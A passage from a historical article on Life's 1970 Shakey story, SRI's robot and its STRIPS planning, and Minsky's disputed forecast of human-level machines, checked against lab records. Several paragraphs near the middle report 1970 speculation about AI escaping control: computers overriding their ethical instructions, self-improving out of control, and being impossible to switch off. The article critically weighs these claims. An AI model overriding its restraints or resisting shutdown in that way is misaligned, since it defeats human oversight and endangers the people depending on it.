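# Life magazine's 1970 "first electronic person" story and early forecasts of human-level machines

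## Shakey and artificial intelligence in 1970

Shakey was a mobile robot that engineers at the Stanford Research Institute (SRI, now SRI International) in Menlo Park, California, built and ran between 1966 and 1972. On 20 November 1970, Life, an American picture weekly with a circulation of about 8.5 million, published Brad Darrach's article about it, *Shaky, the first electronic person* (1970), which spelled the robot's name without the "e". Darrach quoted Marvin Minsky, a leading artificial intelligence (AI) researcher at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), as expecting "a machine with the general intelligence of an average human being" within three to eight years. Minsky denied having said it. Bertram Raphael, who helped lead the Shakey project, said that Darrach had written about things he never saw. People kept citing the article anyway, and Muehlhauser (2016), a study of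 past AI forecasts, counts it among the usual sources for early hype about AI. Whether it deserves that role depends partly on how accurately Darrach reported his interview with Minsky and partly on what AI researchers of the time believed.

### The robot and its builders

Peter Hart, who joined the SRI group that built Shakey, describes the robot as an electronics rack on wheels with sensors mounted on top. His account appears in Kuipers, Feigenbaum and colleagues' *Shakey* (2017), a set of recollections from a conference panel. The designers left off an arm to keep the mechanics simple, so the robot could move things only by pushing them. It had a television camera, a laser range finder to measure the distance to walls and objects, and bump detectors that worked like a cat's whiskers. A radio and video link connected it to a computer in another room, which did nearly all the computing and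 controlled the motors. The robot was named for the way it shook when it stopped abruptly. One researcher thought the name too disrespectful, according to Nils Nilsson's history *The Quest for Artificial Intelligence* (2010).

Charles Rosen started the project. In a 1963 memo he proposed a mobile "automaton" that would combine neural networks, which learn to recognize patterns from examples, with the reasoning programs then coming out of MIT, Stanford and Carnegie. Nilsson, Raphael and Hart led the work after him, according to Robohub's *Shakey is first robot to receive IEEE Milestone award* (2017). The group also hired Minsky as a consultant, and he spent two weeks at SRI in August 1964, well before the project had a contract. Minsky, whom Darrach quoted, therefore knew the group's goals, though he did not build the robot and was not an SRI employee.

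The money came from the Pentagon, through the Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA, later DARPA). Nilsson and his colleagues wrote a first proposal in April 1964. That November Ivan Sutherland, who ran ARPA's computing office, issued a statement of the work he wanted, and after more drafts and a change of personnel at ARPA the contract finally started on 17 March 1966. (Hart dates the proposal that launched the project to January 1965. He probably means one of the later drafts.)

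Sources differ on the project's purpose. An SRI proposal, excerpted on the history site Cyberneticzoo's page *Shakey*, gives the long-range goal as automata for "gathering, processing, and transmitting information in a hostile environment", meaning military reconnaissance, and names 1970 to 1980 as the period. Hart says Rosen wanted a test bed for combining AI's subfields, such as planning, vision, learning and language, which nobody had yet tried to make work together in one machine. The two purposes are compatible, since researchers who want a test bed still have to tell a defense agency what it will get. But the proposal shows that SRI had put an ambitious timetable in writing years before Life took an interest, though only for a reconnaissance machine.

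### What was new about it

Shakey combined autonomous movement with reasoning, which had previously existed separately. In the early 1960s, engineers at Johns Hopkins University built the "Beast", a machine that wandered corridors looking for wall sockets to recharge from. Existing reasoning programs worked with symbols and printed their answers on paper. Shakey took in its surroundings through a camera, worked out a plan, and carried it out with motors.

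The steps went roughly like this. The computer held a model of the robot's world as a list of statements in formal logic, for instance that the robot was at a certain position, that a certain box was pushable, or that a certain doorway joined two rooms. An operator gave it a goal, which was simply another statement to be made true. A planning program called STRIPS (for Stanford Research Institute Problem Solver) then looked for a chain of actions leading from the current list to one that contained the goal. STRIPS knew each action by three things:

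- its preconditions, the statements that must hold before the robot can do it;
- a delete list of statements that may stop being true afterwards;
- an add list of statements that become true.

To plan a move from A to B, for example, STRIPS needed "the robot is at A" to be on the list. It then deleted that entry, added "the robot is at B", and left everything else unchanged. The planner worked backwards, finding an action whose add list helped achieve the goal, treating that action's preconditions as new goals, and repeating this until it reached an action the robot could take immediately.

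The robot then had to carry out the plan. A physical machine is much harder to manage than a program that prints a plan, because wheels slip and boxes slide off the bumper. The SRI group wrote a supervising program, PLANEX, that compared what had happened with what the plan called for and chose a new course from wherever the robot had ended up. The routines for single actions could also recover from errors. If a box slipped away in mid-push, the push routine moved the robot back into contact and kept pushing.

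Shakey operated in an engineered environment, a setting made or simplified to suit a robot's limited sensors and programs. Its builders gave it a few rooms containing large geometric blocks and chose paint that worked well with its camera and range finder.

*Shakey the Robot*, SRI's own short account, calls Shakey the first mobile robot able to perceive and reason about its surroundings. SRI has an obvious interest in that claim, and most of the detailed history comes from people who worked on the project, but the claim has some outside support. At a robotics conference in 2015, a panel that included Rodney Brooks, formerly head of MIT's AI laboratory, and Ruzena Bajcsy of Berkeley agreed that Shakey's biggest contribution was the whole system, the first physical one that could perceive, reason and act. The panel was not fully independent, since it also included Hart and Nilsson, who had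 worked on Shakey, but none of these accounts mentions another candidate for the first such robot.

In 1970, the year of the Life article, the group replaced its first computer, an SDS 940, with a more powerful PDP-10. Around the same time, it began rewriting most of the robot's software. Nilsson dates the completion of STRIPS to "1970 or so". Textbooks describe the rewritten Shakey, but Darrach did his reporting while the group was still making these changes.

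### Life, Darrach and Minsky

Henry Luce, the co-founder of Time Inc., launched Life on 23 November 1936 as a magazine of news photographs. It depended on advertising from the start because, according to NYU Libraries' guide to the *Time Inc. Life Publishing and Business Records*, the average reader could not have afforded a cover price high enough to meet all its costs.

By 1970 Life had an enormous readership but was in financial trouble. MacDougall (1969), in the Wall Street Journal report *Time Inc.'s Trials*, gave its circulation as 8.6 million. *Another Look* (1970), a magazine article from the May before Darrach's piece, gave 8.5 million. These figures are more reliable than the claim in Life's advertisements that 48 million adults and children, one American in four, saw each issue. A full-page color advertisement cost $64,200, about as much as a minute of television time during a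 professional football game, and advertisers increasingly preferred television. Life averaged 91 pages of advertising per issue in 1956 and 54 in 1968. Time Inc. closed the weekly at the end of 1972, after losses that The Harvard Crimson's *Life Magazine Bites the Dust* (1972) put at an estimated $30 million over four years.

Life's editorial style is a better clue to its robot story than its business troubles are. MacDougall found in 1969 that the magazine's stories had become longer and often reflected personal opinion, and a first-person encounter with a robot suits that style very well. Nothing in the business record shows that desperation led Life to seek a sensational robot story. Time Inc. kept its editors apart from its advertising staff, at least in theory, and its people called the two sides "church" and "state".

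Darrach (1921–1997) had worked for Time Inc. since 1945. He reviewed films for Time, where he succeeded the critic James Agee, and wrote profiles of actors and singers, including a 1956 cover story on Marilyn Monroe. He was known for vivid description. Computing was far from his usual subjects, and most of his readers had never seen a computer.

Minsky was a natural person for Darrach to consult. According to Discover magazine's introduction to an interview with him, Minsky had trained in mathematics, and his Princeton dissertation analyzed a learning machine he had built to simulate the brain's neural networks. Darrach places him at Project MAC, a large computing project that MIT began in 1963 with ARPA money and that became one of the main centers of American AI research. The same Pentagon agency therefore funded both Minsky and the SRI group. Edward Feigenbaum, who built some of the field's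 early programs at Stanford, recalled that it was so small that almost everyone in it knew almost everyone else.

### What programs and computers could do

According to Feigenbaum's contribution to Kuipers and colleagues, artificial intelligence produced few powerful ideas in its first decade, from 1956 to 1966. The main one was heuristic search, in which a program uses rules of thumb to try promising sequences of steps first instead of trying every possible one. Researchers had used it to write a program that proved theorems in logic (the Logic Theorist of Allen Newell, Cliff Shaw and Herbert Simon), another that proved theorems in geometry, and others that solved calculus problems. Work on vision had got as far as finding lines and curves in an image and assembling them into a description of an object. Researchers talked a great deal about generality, but each of these programs handled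 only one kind of task.

Darrach wrote that a checkers program could beat all but a few of the world's best players and that Mac Hack, a chess program, could outplay some gifted amateurs. He names no match or opponent to support the checkers claim, so it is best read as an enthusiast's rating. He was much more cautious about language. He credited Shakey with about 100 words of written English and said that no program could handle a large vocabulary or converse easily on a broad range of subjects. Seymour Papert, Minsky's colleague, explains in the article that it takes a page of instructions to tell a computer that Mary, who had a little lamb, did not have it for lunch.

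All of this ran on very small computers. Feigenbaum gives these figures, with a desktop machine of about 2015 for comparison:

| Machine | Operations per second | Memory |
|---|---|---|
| IBM 650 (late 1950s) | at most 2,500 | 20,000 digits |
| IBM's large transistorized computer (1959) | 100,000 | about 150,000 bytes |
| DEC PDP-6 (the largest DEC machine on sale in 1966) | 250,000 additions | about 150,000 bytes |
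| Apple Mac Pro (about 2015) | 4 billion | 16 billion bytes |

The units do not match exactly, but the desktop machine is about 16,000 times faster than the PDP-6 and has about 100,000 times the memory. For most of that first decade, most researchers could not sit at a terminal and get an answer while they waited.

Life's readers got a more hopeful picture of the hardware. Darrach wrote that the largest standard computer on the market stored about 36 million bits, or 4.5 million bytes, but that a machine already being designed would hold more than a trillion bits, which by one estimate was the capacity of a human brain. He added that programming mattered more than size, but a reader who accepted the brain estimate could easily have concluded that the hardware half of the problem was nearly solved.

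### What a forecast has to state

A human-level machine can do about the full range of intellectual work that an average person can. A forecast horizon is the time between a forecast and the date by which the forecaster expects the event. Counting from the article's publication, the horizon in the Minsky quotation ends between November 1973 and November 1978. Darrach also reported that other researchers commonly asked for 15 years, which would end in 1985.

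The prediction's dates are clear enough, but the event it describes is not. The Minsky quotation illustrates average human intelligence with five examples: the machine will read Shakespeare, grease a car, play office politics, tell a joke and have a fight. Reading Shakespeare could mean turning printed letters into text or explaining why Hamlet hesitates. A computer of 1970 could print a joke that somebody had typed into it, which presumably does not count, though the wording does not rule it out. It is also unclear whether one machine has to do all five. Two honest judges could therefore disagree about whether the same machine had fulfilled the prediction.

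Other forecasts from the period were also vague. Simon said in 1957 that machines would handle the whole range of problems the human mind had tackled "in a visible future", which, as Muehlhauser points out, is not a timeline. A 1972 poll asked computer scientists about intelligence at the "adult human level", a phrase similar to the one attributed to Minsky, and left them to decide what would qualify. There may be no natural threshold for human-level intelligence. Nilsson defines intelligence as the quality that lets something function "appropriately and with foresight in its environment", and he argues that this takes many separate abilities, each ranging by degrees from primitive to human. If he is right, a machine can surpass the average person in some of these abilities and be far worse in others, so a forecaster who says only "human-level" has not specified which abilities matter.

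Some forecasts were specific enough to test. In a 1950 paper, the mathematician Alan Turing made one that the roboticist Rodney Brooks has since reviewed in detail. Turing gave a year (2000), a memory size (a billion binary digits, or about 128 megabytes), a test (whether a person questioning the machine could tell it from a human being) and a success rate. People still dispute whether that test measures intelligence, but anyone can run it and count the results. Even Darrach's article contains a testable prediction, that Mac Hack would probably "master the masters" at chess in four or five years, which could be checked against the results of public games.

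Vague wording in a forecast does the most harm when machines in the target year meet some reasonable interpretations of it but not others, because the forecaster's admirers and critics can each pick the interpretation they like. It does little harm when the machines fall short on every reasonable interpretation.

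## What the press printed about Shakey, and the Life article in detail

Reporters had been writing about Shakey for more than three years before Darrach wrote about it in Life, and the earliest of them took a far more modest view of the robot.

### Coverage before and alongside Life

On 1 May 1967, the engineering trade magazine *Electronics* ran a report on three American projects. *Intelligent robots* (Maguire and Arnold, 1967), whose headline continued "slow learners", described SRI's unfinished wheeled machine, a camera and mechanical arm that Minsky was developing at MIT, and a similar system that John McCarthy was assembling at Stanford University. Under a labeled drawing of SRI's machine, the reporters warned that the machine had little in common with the public's idea of a robot.

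According to Maguire and Arnold, Minsky and the few others in the field generally avoided the word "robot" because it made people think of science fiction. Minsky liked to call his machine a "visually controlled manipulator", though he also told the magazine that his project was "to build a robot". He was careful in describing what the machine could do. It could only stack identical blocks, and he conceded that the system was "minimal in many respects". Next he wanted it to build a house with an arched roof out of curved blocks, for which it would have to work out whether a given block would fit a given space.

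Rosen was just as guarded. He wanted a "somewhat autonomous" machine that "trots around and does simple tasks". It would start on a laboratory floor, mapping simple shapes that the group set out. He hoped to send it later along the hallway to room K-20 to pick up a waste basket and carry it to room K-60, but he did not know when. "Can a dog do as well?" he joked. He thought the machine could replace the mail boy, at considerable expense. The main difficulty was that nobody knew how to make "a computer representation of the real world". Rosen said that people recognize a chair without a detailed program for chairs, while his field barely knew how to begin on line drawings.

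None of the three researchers gave Maguire and Arnold a date for a machine with human intelligence. This is only weak evidence of what the researchers expected, because the reporters were asking about hardware and may never have raised the question. But it does show that Minsky and Rosen could describe this line of work to the press without mentioning genius-level machines.

The New York Times followed with an article on Shakey and the robot projects at MIT and Stanford. Sources disagree about the year, but 1968 is the best supported. SRI gives 10 April 1968, as does an older history page by its Artificial Intelligence Center. Wikipedia gives 10 April 1969, and *Nils Nilsson, pioneer in robotics and artificial intelligence, dies at 86*, a Stanford News obituary, places the Times, National Geographic and Life articles together in "1969-70". SRI's two pages share much of their wording and so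 count as one source, but SRI is the institution the Times was writing about. Wikipedia has the same day and month, so its year looks like a copying error, and the obituary writer was probably rounding. If 1968 is right, the Times covered Shakey well before it was complete, because Raphael, in a 1976 book that Cyberneticzoo quotes, dated the first finished version to late 1969.

The date of SRI's own film matters more, because a 1969 film could have given Darrach his robot scene. The Artificial Intelligence Center dates its 24-minute film to 1969. But Stanford University Libraries' catalog record gives 1972, Nilsson refers to "the 1972 Shakey film", and an archive finding aid has the same year and lists Hart and Nilsson as the producers. The center's page also points to the later date, because it gives the size of Shakey's programs "when the movie was made" in 36-bit words, the length the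 PDP-10 used, while the older SDS 940 used 24-bit words. The titles differ slightly, so SRI may have made an earlier film too, but the one in the archives came out about two years after the Life article.

National Geographic printed a picture of Shakey in November 1970, the same month as Life, in an article on the uses and future of computers. Cyberneticzoo reproduces a magazine caption that probably comes from it, though the site does not name the magazine. In the caption, a "man-high mechanism" called Shakey "prowls a room" at SRI, looking for a way through a maze of obstacles. It follows a dead-end path, feels its way with its "cat-whisker antennas" and eventually zigzags to the goal. The computer then draws a better route based on what the robot bumped into. The caption's writer used animal words as much as Darrach did, but kept the robot in one room, included its wrong turn, and attributed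 to SRI's scientists the idea that such machines might someday explore places like Mars.

Three years earlier, Life had been skeptical about thinking machines. In October 1967 it ran a long feature explaining computers, and Graham-Cumming (2026), in *The eerie interface of man and machine (Life Magazine, October 1967)*, reproduces the part on whether a machine could learn to think. The writer allowed that engineers could in theory connect many computers to imitate the brain's layers. But the writer said that equipment with even one-twentieth of the brain's capacity would fill several barns, and nobody would know how to connect it, because scientists had nothing like a wiring diagram of the brain and were unlikely to get one soon. Programming it would be just as hard. A veteran programmer told the magazine that people need 15 to 20 years to program their children, and that a machine might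 take in millions of facts a day for three years and still answer "5" when asked to add 2 and 2.

Darrach gave nearly the opposite account of the hardware. He wrote that the planned computer, with room for a trillion bits, his estimate of the brain's capacity, would fit in a six-foot cube. Very little of the difference between the barns and the cube can be due to three years of progress. The 1967 writer seems to have been counting all the working parts a brain would need, while Darrach counted only stored bits, which makes it much easier for a computer to look comparable to a brain. Life evidently had no settled view on the subject. The confidence of the 1970 article came mostly from Darrach and the people he interviewed.

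### The errand and the moon

The article started on page 58B of an issue whose cover story was about co-ed dormitories. The words "a machine with a mind of its own" appeared under the title. Darrach thought the robot looked like an ice-cream wagon that needed painting, with a metal contraption of lenses and cables on top. "Meet Shaky," said the young scientist who was showing him around SRI. "The first electronic person." Darrach looked for a sign that the man was joking and found none. By Darrach's account, the phrase in Life's title came from this scientist, whom he did not name.

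In Darrach's telling, the scientist typed an order to push the block off the platform. A glass prism in the robot's "face" began to spin, and the robot rolled out of the room and along a corridor at about four miles an hour, guiding itself by the baseboards. At every open door it stopped to look in. In the fourth room it found a platform, a foot high and eight feet long, with a large wooden block on it, and stood still for about five seconds. Darrach thought its wheels were too small for the climb, then got gooseflesh because he felt that Shakey was thinking the same thing. The robot turned its head until it found a ramp across the room, and pushed the ramp against the platform. Only one corner was touching, so it went around and nudged the ramp until the gap closed. Then it drove up and gently pushed the block off.

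This is the only place in the article where Darrach described a machine working in front of him, and Raphael disputed that he saw it. The trip resembles the hallway errand that Rosen hoped for in 1967. Rosen's machine would also have had to find the rooms itself, but its orders would have given their numbers, while the order to push the block off the platform named no room. Even if every movement happened as Darrach described it, he supplied the thought about the wheels himself. The robot would have stood just as still if the computer in the other room had been busy processing a picture.

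Darrach wrote that the task would tax a lively four-year-old. The comparison was his own, and he cited no test with children. It covered only one task, and he did not claim that the robot and the child were equally intelligent, though a hurried reader might well have thought so. A child who found the puzzle hard would still have seen the ramp at a glance, and seeing was one of the hardest things for Shakey.

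Darrach then reported that Rosen, Nilsson and Raphael thought the robot capable of far more sophisticated routines. With "the right devices" and some basic instructions, he wrote, Shakey could travel on the moon for months without any direction from Earth, gathering rocks, drilling cores, taking photographs and deciding for itself to lay planks across crevices. He attributed this claim to nobody, but it follows a sentence that names all three project leaders, so readers could easily have taken it as their opinion. The "right devices" would have had to be substantial additions, because Shakey had no arm to lift a rock or a plank, and nearly all of its computing took place in a machine that it could not carry.

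The article next claimed that Shakey's "brain" proves machines can think. Darrach accurately reported the computer's capacity as more than 7 million bits. The Artificial Intelligence Center lists the PDP-10 with 192K words of 36 bits each, or 196,608 × 36 = 7,077,888 bits. (The transcript on Cyberneticzoo has 1 million, a copying error.) His reasoning was much weaker. He quoted definitions of thinking that mention exercising judgment and reflecting in order to reach a conclusion, then wrote that the computer was better than the human mind in "some of these respects." His examples were recall and mathematical agility, neither of which was in the definitions.

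### The Minsky quotation

At this point Darrach brought in Minsky, a "42-year-old polymath" who had recently spoken to him "with quiet certitude". The quotation runs to four sentences, and each adds a claim:

1. A machine with average human intelligence will exist "in from three to eight years".
2. It will be a machine that can "read Shakespeare, grease a car, play office politics, tell a joke" and "have a fight".
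3. From then on it will "educate itself with fantastic speed".
4. It will be "at genius level" in a few months, and after a few more "its powers will be incalculable".

The examples in the second sentence are vague but well chosen as a test. Programs in 1970 could already handle formal puzzles like chess or proofs in logic, but none of the examples is that kind of problem. Office politics requires understanding other people's motives. Greasing a car requires hands, so the forecast covers robots as well as programs.

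The forecast goes much further in the third and fourth sentences, where the machine advances from average intelligence to beyond measurement in perhaps a year. Even at the slow end of the forecast, that would happen by around 1979. Average human beings do not educate themselves to genius level in a few months, and nothing in the quotation explains why a machine with the same intelligence would. It might think faster, never tire, or be able to improve its own design. Darrach raised the idea of self-improving computers only several pages later.

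Darrach wrote that he smiled at his "instant credulity", as people do when a clever piece of science fiction has taken them in, and then checked the forecast with others in AI. Many of them called Minsky's timetable "somewhat wishful", and a common remark was "give us 15 years". According to Darrach, all of them agreed that such a machine would come and that it could set off a third industrial revolution and wipe out war and poverty.

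This passage is the article's most valuable evidence of what the field believed in 1970, but it is very hard to weigh because Darrach did not say how many people he asked or who they were. He named a dozen living researchers besides Minsky, but none of them gives a date for a human-level machine in the article. Somebody who asks for 15 years instead of eight disputes the schedule but accepts everything else, so readers who shared Darrach's first doubts would have finished the paragraph more convinced than they began it.

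After describing these hopes, Darrach gave a first warning. He wrote that "a number of computer scientists" feared the godsend might turn into a Golem, the artificial servant of Jewish legend that gets out of its maker's control. Minsky was the only one he quoted, saying that man's "limited mind" might not be able to control "such immense mentalities".

### The five faculties

Darrach next explained how Shakey worked. He began by crediting "Ronald" Turing (he meant Alan) with proving that a computer can process any kind of information. He wrote that Shakey's core resembled the human central nervous system, with five systems of circuits that matched "sensation, reason, language, memory, ego". The ego started and stopped the other systems, assigned problems and sent orders to the motors.

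Each of these names referred to something real, since Shakey had sensors, a stored model of its surroundings, a planner, a small vocabulary and a program in charge of carrying out plans. But Nilsson describes the later version of the same software as three layers of programs, which does not suggest a nervous system. The lowest layer ran the motors and collected sensor data, the middle one supervised simple actions such as moving to a given spot, and the top one made plans. Calling the program that carried out plans an "ego" added no information about what it did, and it allowed Darrach to conclude that the whole behaved "very much like a rudimentary person".

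Darrach's account of vision is clearer. The computer separated dark areas of the picture from light ones and treated a sharp boundary as an edge. It could usually guess the object from a few edges, without seeing the far side. Darrach added that Shakey's makers could teach it to recognize a familiar face "merely by adding a few equations". He was similarly generous about reasoning by analogy, writing that a robot that could use a ramp would quickly work out how to use steps if it were "slightly more advanced" and had legs.

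For harder decisions Shakey would need what Darrach called "soft thinking", the ability to guess shrewdly and make the best of a bad situation. He credited Newell and Simon with showing how to approach this. As he explained their method, the computer first looks for the general category in which a solution probably lies, searches only there, and accepts a good answer rather than a perfect one. His example was an MIT professor's program that picked stocks the way a certain banker did for his trust accounts. It chose the same stock as the banker in 21 of 25 cases, and the banker said its other four choices would have suited the portfolio just as well. The result is respectable, but the professor had written the banker's own criteria into the program, so much of the credit belongs to his analysis of the banker.

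This middle part of the article also contains most of its practical doubts. Darrach wrote that computers were "in nursery school" with ordinary language and could hardly tell spoken words from noise. No program could learn by browsing through a book or watching television, as a person does. That autumn Minsky and Papert had begun a two-year "crash attack" on the learning problem, trying to get a computer to understand nursery rhymes such as *Mary Had a Little Lamb*. Darrach should have connected this project with the forecast he had printed a few pages before, in which Minsky expected a machine to read Shakespeare by 1978 at the latest.

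Darrach then went back to the ramp. If someone moved the platform during the task, he wrote, Shakey would look for it again and keep pushing. An unnamed SRI scientist told him that the person who had moved it would feel "hunted by an intelligent machine". Darrach thought the robot could already work in warehouses and libraries and on assembly lines with very little change, but would need much better memory and thinking in less orderly places. That limit was sensible, but it makes his claim about the moon look even stranger, because the moon is not orderly.

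### From programs that write programs to people as pets

The next several pages of the article don't mention Shakey. To get from a robot that moved blocks to machines that ruled people, Darrach needed computers with wills of their own, and he looked for them in other laboratories.

Darrach started with artificial personalities. At the University of Texas, the psychologist John Loehlin had written a program called Aldous with three emotions. Love made it signal approach, fear made it signal withdrawal, and anger made it signal attack. Loehlin could change its "personality" by altering how strong or how likely the responses were. Kenneth Colby, a psychoanalyst at Stanford, had given a program conflicting beliefs about loving and hating its father, and let it talk to a second program that played the psychiatrist. According to Darrach, there were so many possible exchanges that Colby could never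 be sure what the "patient" would decide. Both projects were real, and Darrach explained them well enough for a reader to see how simple they were. Aldous's "fear" was a labeled signal, far from actual fear, and Colby's program could surprise him without having a will.

The more important step concerned programs that write programs. The geneticist Joshua Lederberg and Feigenbaum were using a computer at Stanford to solve chemistry problems, and writing a new program for each one was slowing them down. Lederberg wondered whether they could teach the computer how they wrote the programs and let it program itself. Darrach reported some initial success in chemistry. He wrote that Lederberg had become convinced that the same approach would work in any field, and that computers would fairly soon write programs that wrote further programs, and so on. Everything the article later says about runaway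 machines depends on this generalization from chemistry to every field. Lederberg was a distinguished scientist, but Darrach gave no result from outside chemistry to support his opinion.

Darrach asked Peter Ossorio, whom he described as a philosopher at the University of Colorado, whether such computers would be independent of people. Ossorio told him that any system has free will if it does one thing after another and has more options than it can use, and that this includes people and computers. By that definition, ordinary computers already had free will without writing their own programs, and had done no harm with it, so the definition gives no particular reason to worry about the new ones.

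Darrach finally turned to the skeptics. He wrote that many computer scientists thought people who talked about computer autonomy were indulging in "a lot of cybernetic hoopla", but he did not name or quote any of them, or give their reasons. He dismissed most of them as engineers who worked on technical problems of hardware and were preoccupied with the machines' mechanical operations. Knowing what went on inside the machines could just as well have made them good judges of whether the machines had wills. Other experts expected computers to become autonomous but seriously doubted that circuits would ever capture "the finer psychic processes" of the mind. Their doubts seem to conflict with his earlier statement that all the AI researchers he consulted expected a human-level machine. Perhaps Darrach was describing different people, or perhaps the doubters expected a machine that could match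 human work without matching human feeling. Either way, computer experts were clearly less united than his earlier paragraph suggests.

The rest of the article assumes that autonomy is coming. Minsky expected some good from it, because the machine that had "dehumanized man" could also "rehumanize him". Once computers did all the routine work, billions of people could spend their time more or less as they liked. Simon worried that the work ethic might crumble too fast and leave masses of people with "the diseases of leisure".

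Darrach considered dependence a greater danger. If somebody disconnected the computers behind America's telephones, power grids, airlines, mail and government offices, he wrote, those services would be in immediate trouble. Doctors were starting to rely on computer diagnosis, and AI experts believed that planners would gradually hand over nearly complete control of the national economy. The Defense Department "may well be forced" to let machines direct military policy, and in time diplomats would defer to computers that simulated the Soviet state. Any reader could have confirmed the first claim, but Darrach named nobody in support of the others, and he moved from using a computer to obeying one without noting the difference.

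Minsky told Darrach there was no guarantee that the machines would act in people's interest unless people provided one, which would not be easy. In Darrach's account, programmers could have a supercomputer test important decisions for their value to human beings, but an autonomous computer could presumably write another program that overrode those "ethical" instructions. He added that this would require no malice from the computer, only creativity that overcame an outside restraint.

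The men at Project MAC had a worse possibility in mind. A computer that could program a computer would soon lead to one that could design and build a better computer, which could do the same again, "and so on indefinitely". Minsky was afraid that the spiral "could get out of control". The spiral could also explain the sudden rise to genius level in his earlier quotation, but there the machine educates itself and its hardware stays the same. The spiral requires machines that can design and manufacture new hardware, and Darrach gave no example of a computer that could do either.

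Darrach then asked why nobody could just unplug the computer. Minsky replied that for a country whose defense or whole economy ran on such a system, switching it off would be "like cutting off its food supply". He added that the Russians were only about three years behind and would then have America at their mercy. This is the best argument in the second half of the article. It requires only a country that cannot manage without the computer and has a rival waiting, so it holds even if the computer has no free will and is not very intelligent. Minsky and Papert concluded that people must solve the problem of control before they put computers in charge of systems essential to society's survival.

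That advice is easy to overlook because the article's most memorable line comes right after it. Darrach wrote that a computer running the economy or the nuclear defenses might rate its own efficiency above its ethical duty and destroy the social order or mankind itself. Minsky said that once the computers had control, people might never get it back, and "If we're lucky, they might decide to keep us as pets." Life printed the line again in large type beside a photograph of Shakey and one of its makers facing each other.

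In the closing paragraphs, Darrach asked Minsky whether evolution in circuits had replaced evolution in living matter. "And why not?" Minsky answered, since the brain was "just a computer that happens to be made out of meat". Darrach stared at him, saw that he was smiling, and took the smile as a sign that Minsky had lived too long among ideas and circuits. The smile could also have meant that Minsky was teasing him, a possibility Darrach did not raise. If so, it would greatly affect how seriously to take the remark about pets, and perhaps the forecast of three to eight years.

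Darrach still found Minsky admirable, even heroic. He reserved his scorn for lesser researchers who thought only about their circuits, and for the Pentagon officials who paid for most of the work and, according to Minsky, ignored his repeated warnings. Hoping to be cheered up, Darrach went to Ross Quillian, an expert on computer memory who struck him as one of the best-balanced men in the field. Quillian hoped that people and machines could work together without conflict, but he knew which side he would take if they could not: "My loyalties go to intelligent life, no matter in what medium it may arise." Darrach ends the article with that quotation and adds no comment. Quillian was stating a moral preference in case of a conflict and did not say he expected one, but as the last line of the article, the quotation reads as if he had already switched sides.

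Darrach quoted Minsky directly in nine passages, more than anyone else, and until Quillian's remark Minsky is the only named person quoted on the danger of machines getting out of control. The other researchers mostly described their own projects. So if Darrach misheard Minsky, embellished what he said, or missed a joke, the second half of the article loses most of its support. Shakey's errand, even if it happened exactly as Life described it, is evidence about planning and pushing, and has no bearing on whether computers will redesign themselves or take over a national economy.

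### What the article predicted

Some of the article's forecasts have dates, and others are specific enough to check without a date. The years in this table are counted from November 1970.

| Forecast | Whose it is in the article | When |
|---|---|---|
| A machine with average human intelligence | Minsky | Three to eight years (1973 to 1978) |
| The same machine at genius level, then with "incalculable" powers | Minsky | "A few months" for each step |
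| A human-level machine on a slower schedule | Unnamed AI researchers | 15 years (1985) |
| Mac Hack beats the chess masters | Darrach, who says "probably" | Four or five years (1974 or 1975) |
| A computer that stores over a trillion bits in a six-foot cube | Darrach | No date, but "already planned" |
| Programs that write programs in any field | Lederberg | "Reasonably near future" |
| Computers that design and build more intelligent computers | The men at Project MAC | "Fairly short order" after computers can program computers |
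| Shakey recognizes a familiar face | Darrach | No date; needs "a few equations" |
| Shakey works in warehouses, libraries and on assembly lines | Darrach | No date; needs "very little change" |
| Shakey explores the moon for months without instructions | Darrach | No date; needs "the right devices" |
| Computers take nearly complete control of economic planning | Unnamed AI experts | "Gradually" |
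| Machines direct military policy | Darrach, who says "may well" | No date |
| Diplomats leave their judgments to computers | Unnamed scientists | "In time" |

The table omits the nursery-rhyme project because Darrach gave its length, two years, but not what Minsky and Papert expected to have at the end. His claims about Shakey are undated, but they can still be checked because he said how little would have to change. If engineers needed decades of new research to put a robot like Shakey to work in an ordinary warehouse, then "very little change" was wrong, whatever year they managed it. The forecasts about planners and diplomats are much harder to prove wrong, because they have no deadline and a supporter can always answer that the time has not come yet.

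## The article checked against the laboratory's records

Shakey's errand is the only part of Darrach's article that readers can check against engineering reports from the same years. The reports confirm its central task. Shakey could push a ramp to a platform, roll up the ramp and push a box off the platform, and SRI photographed the task 13 months before Life published the story. The reports don't support the fast trip down a corridor or the search of one office after another, and some of them nearly rule both out.

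### The experiment with the ramp

L. Stephen Coles, who wrote the program that translated English orders for Shakey, ran the ramp experiment. Cyberneticzoo reproduces four photographs of it, dated 7 October 1969. The caption gives the order as "PUSH THE BOX OFF THE PLATFORM", and Darrach's version differs only in using "block" instead of "box".

*An Experimental Mobile Automaton* (Rosen, 1970) described the ramp task as the hardest of three. In the easiest, an experimenter typed in a destination and the robot found its way there around obstacles. In the next, it pushed several objects together. Before giving the order for the ramp task, the experimenters entered some general rules about using a ramp to get from the floor to the height of a platform. The program worked out how to apply these rules to a particular ramp, platform and box, which was still a considerable achievement in 1969. But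 Shakey did not discover what a ramp is for, although a reader of *Life* might suppose it did.

The task was a version of the monkey-and-bananas problem, a standard puzzle in early AI. A monkey is in a room where bananas hang out of reach and a box stands in a corner. To get the bananas, the monkey has to walk away from them, push the box underneath and climb up. A program that only takes steps towards its goal can't solve the problem. In the SRI version, the ramp replaced the monkey's box, and the box on the platform replaced the bananas.

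Rosen wrote that the robot "quite often fails to do this task" because the program had the positions of the objects slightly wrong, the wheels slipped, or the robot pushed badly. He wrote the paper in July 1970 for a conference of nuclear engineers in Washington that November. Life reported a perfect run the same month as the conference.

Darrach may also have misjudged the height of the platform, which he put at one foot. According to the technical reports that SRI reprinted in 1984, the original specification required the vehicle to handle slopes of up to ten percent. A ramp that rises one foot at that slope is ten feet long, longer than the eight-foot platform in the article. Rosen called the platform "shallow", so it was probably lower than a foot.

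### How a typed order became movement

The first version of Shakey, the one in the photographs, used a theorem prover rather than the STRIPS planner. A theorem prover is a program that works out whether a statement follows from a set of other statements. Raphael (1972), in *Robot Research at Stanford Research Institute*, explained the method with a simpler task, closing a window.

The program starts with three facts: the robot is at position A in the starting situation, S0; the window W is open in S0; and the window is at position B. It also has general rules about actions. Going from one place to another produces a new situation in which the robot is at the second place. Shutting an open window at the robot's own position produces a new situation in which the window is closed. Under another rule, an open window stays open while the robot moves. People take that for granted, but it has to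 be stated here because a theorem prover can reason only from what it is given.

Coles's program translated a typed order into a statement in logic. For the window, the statement is that some situation exists in which W is closed. The theorem prover assumed the opposite, that no such situation exists, and looked for a contradiction. In finding one, it also identified the situation:

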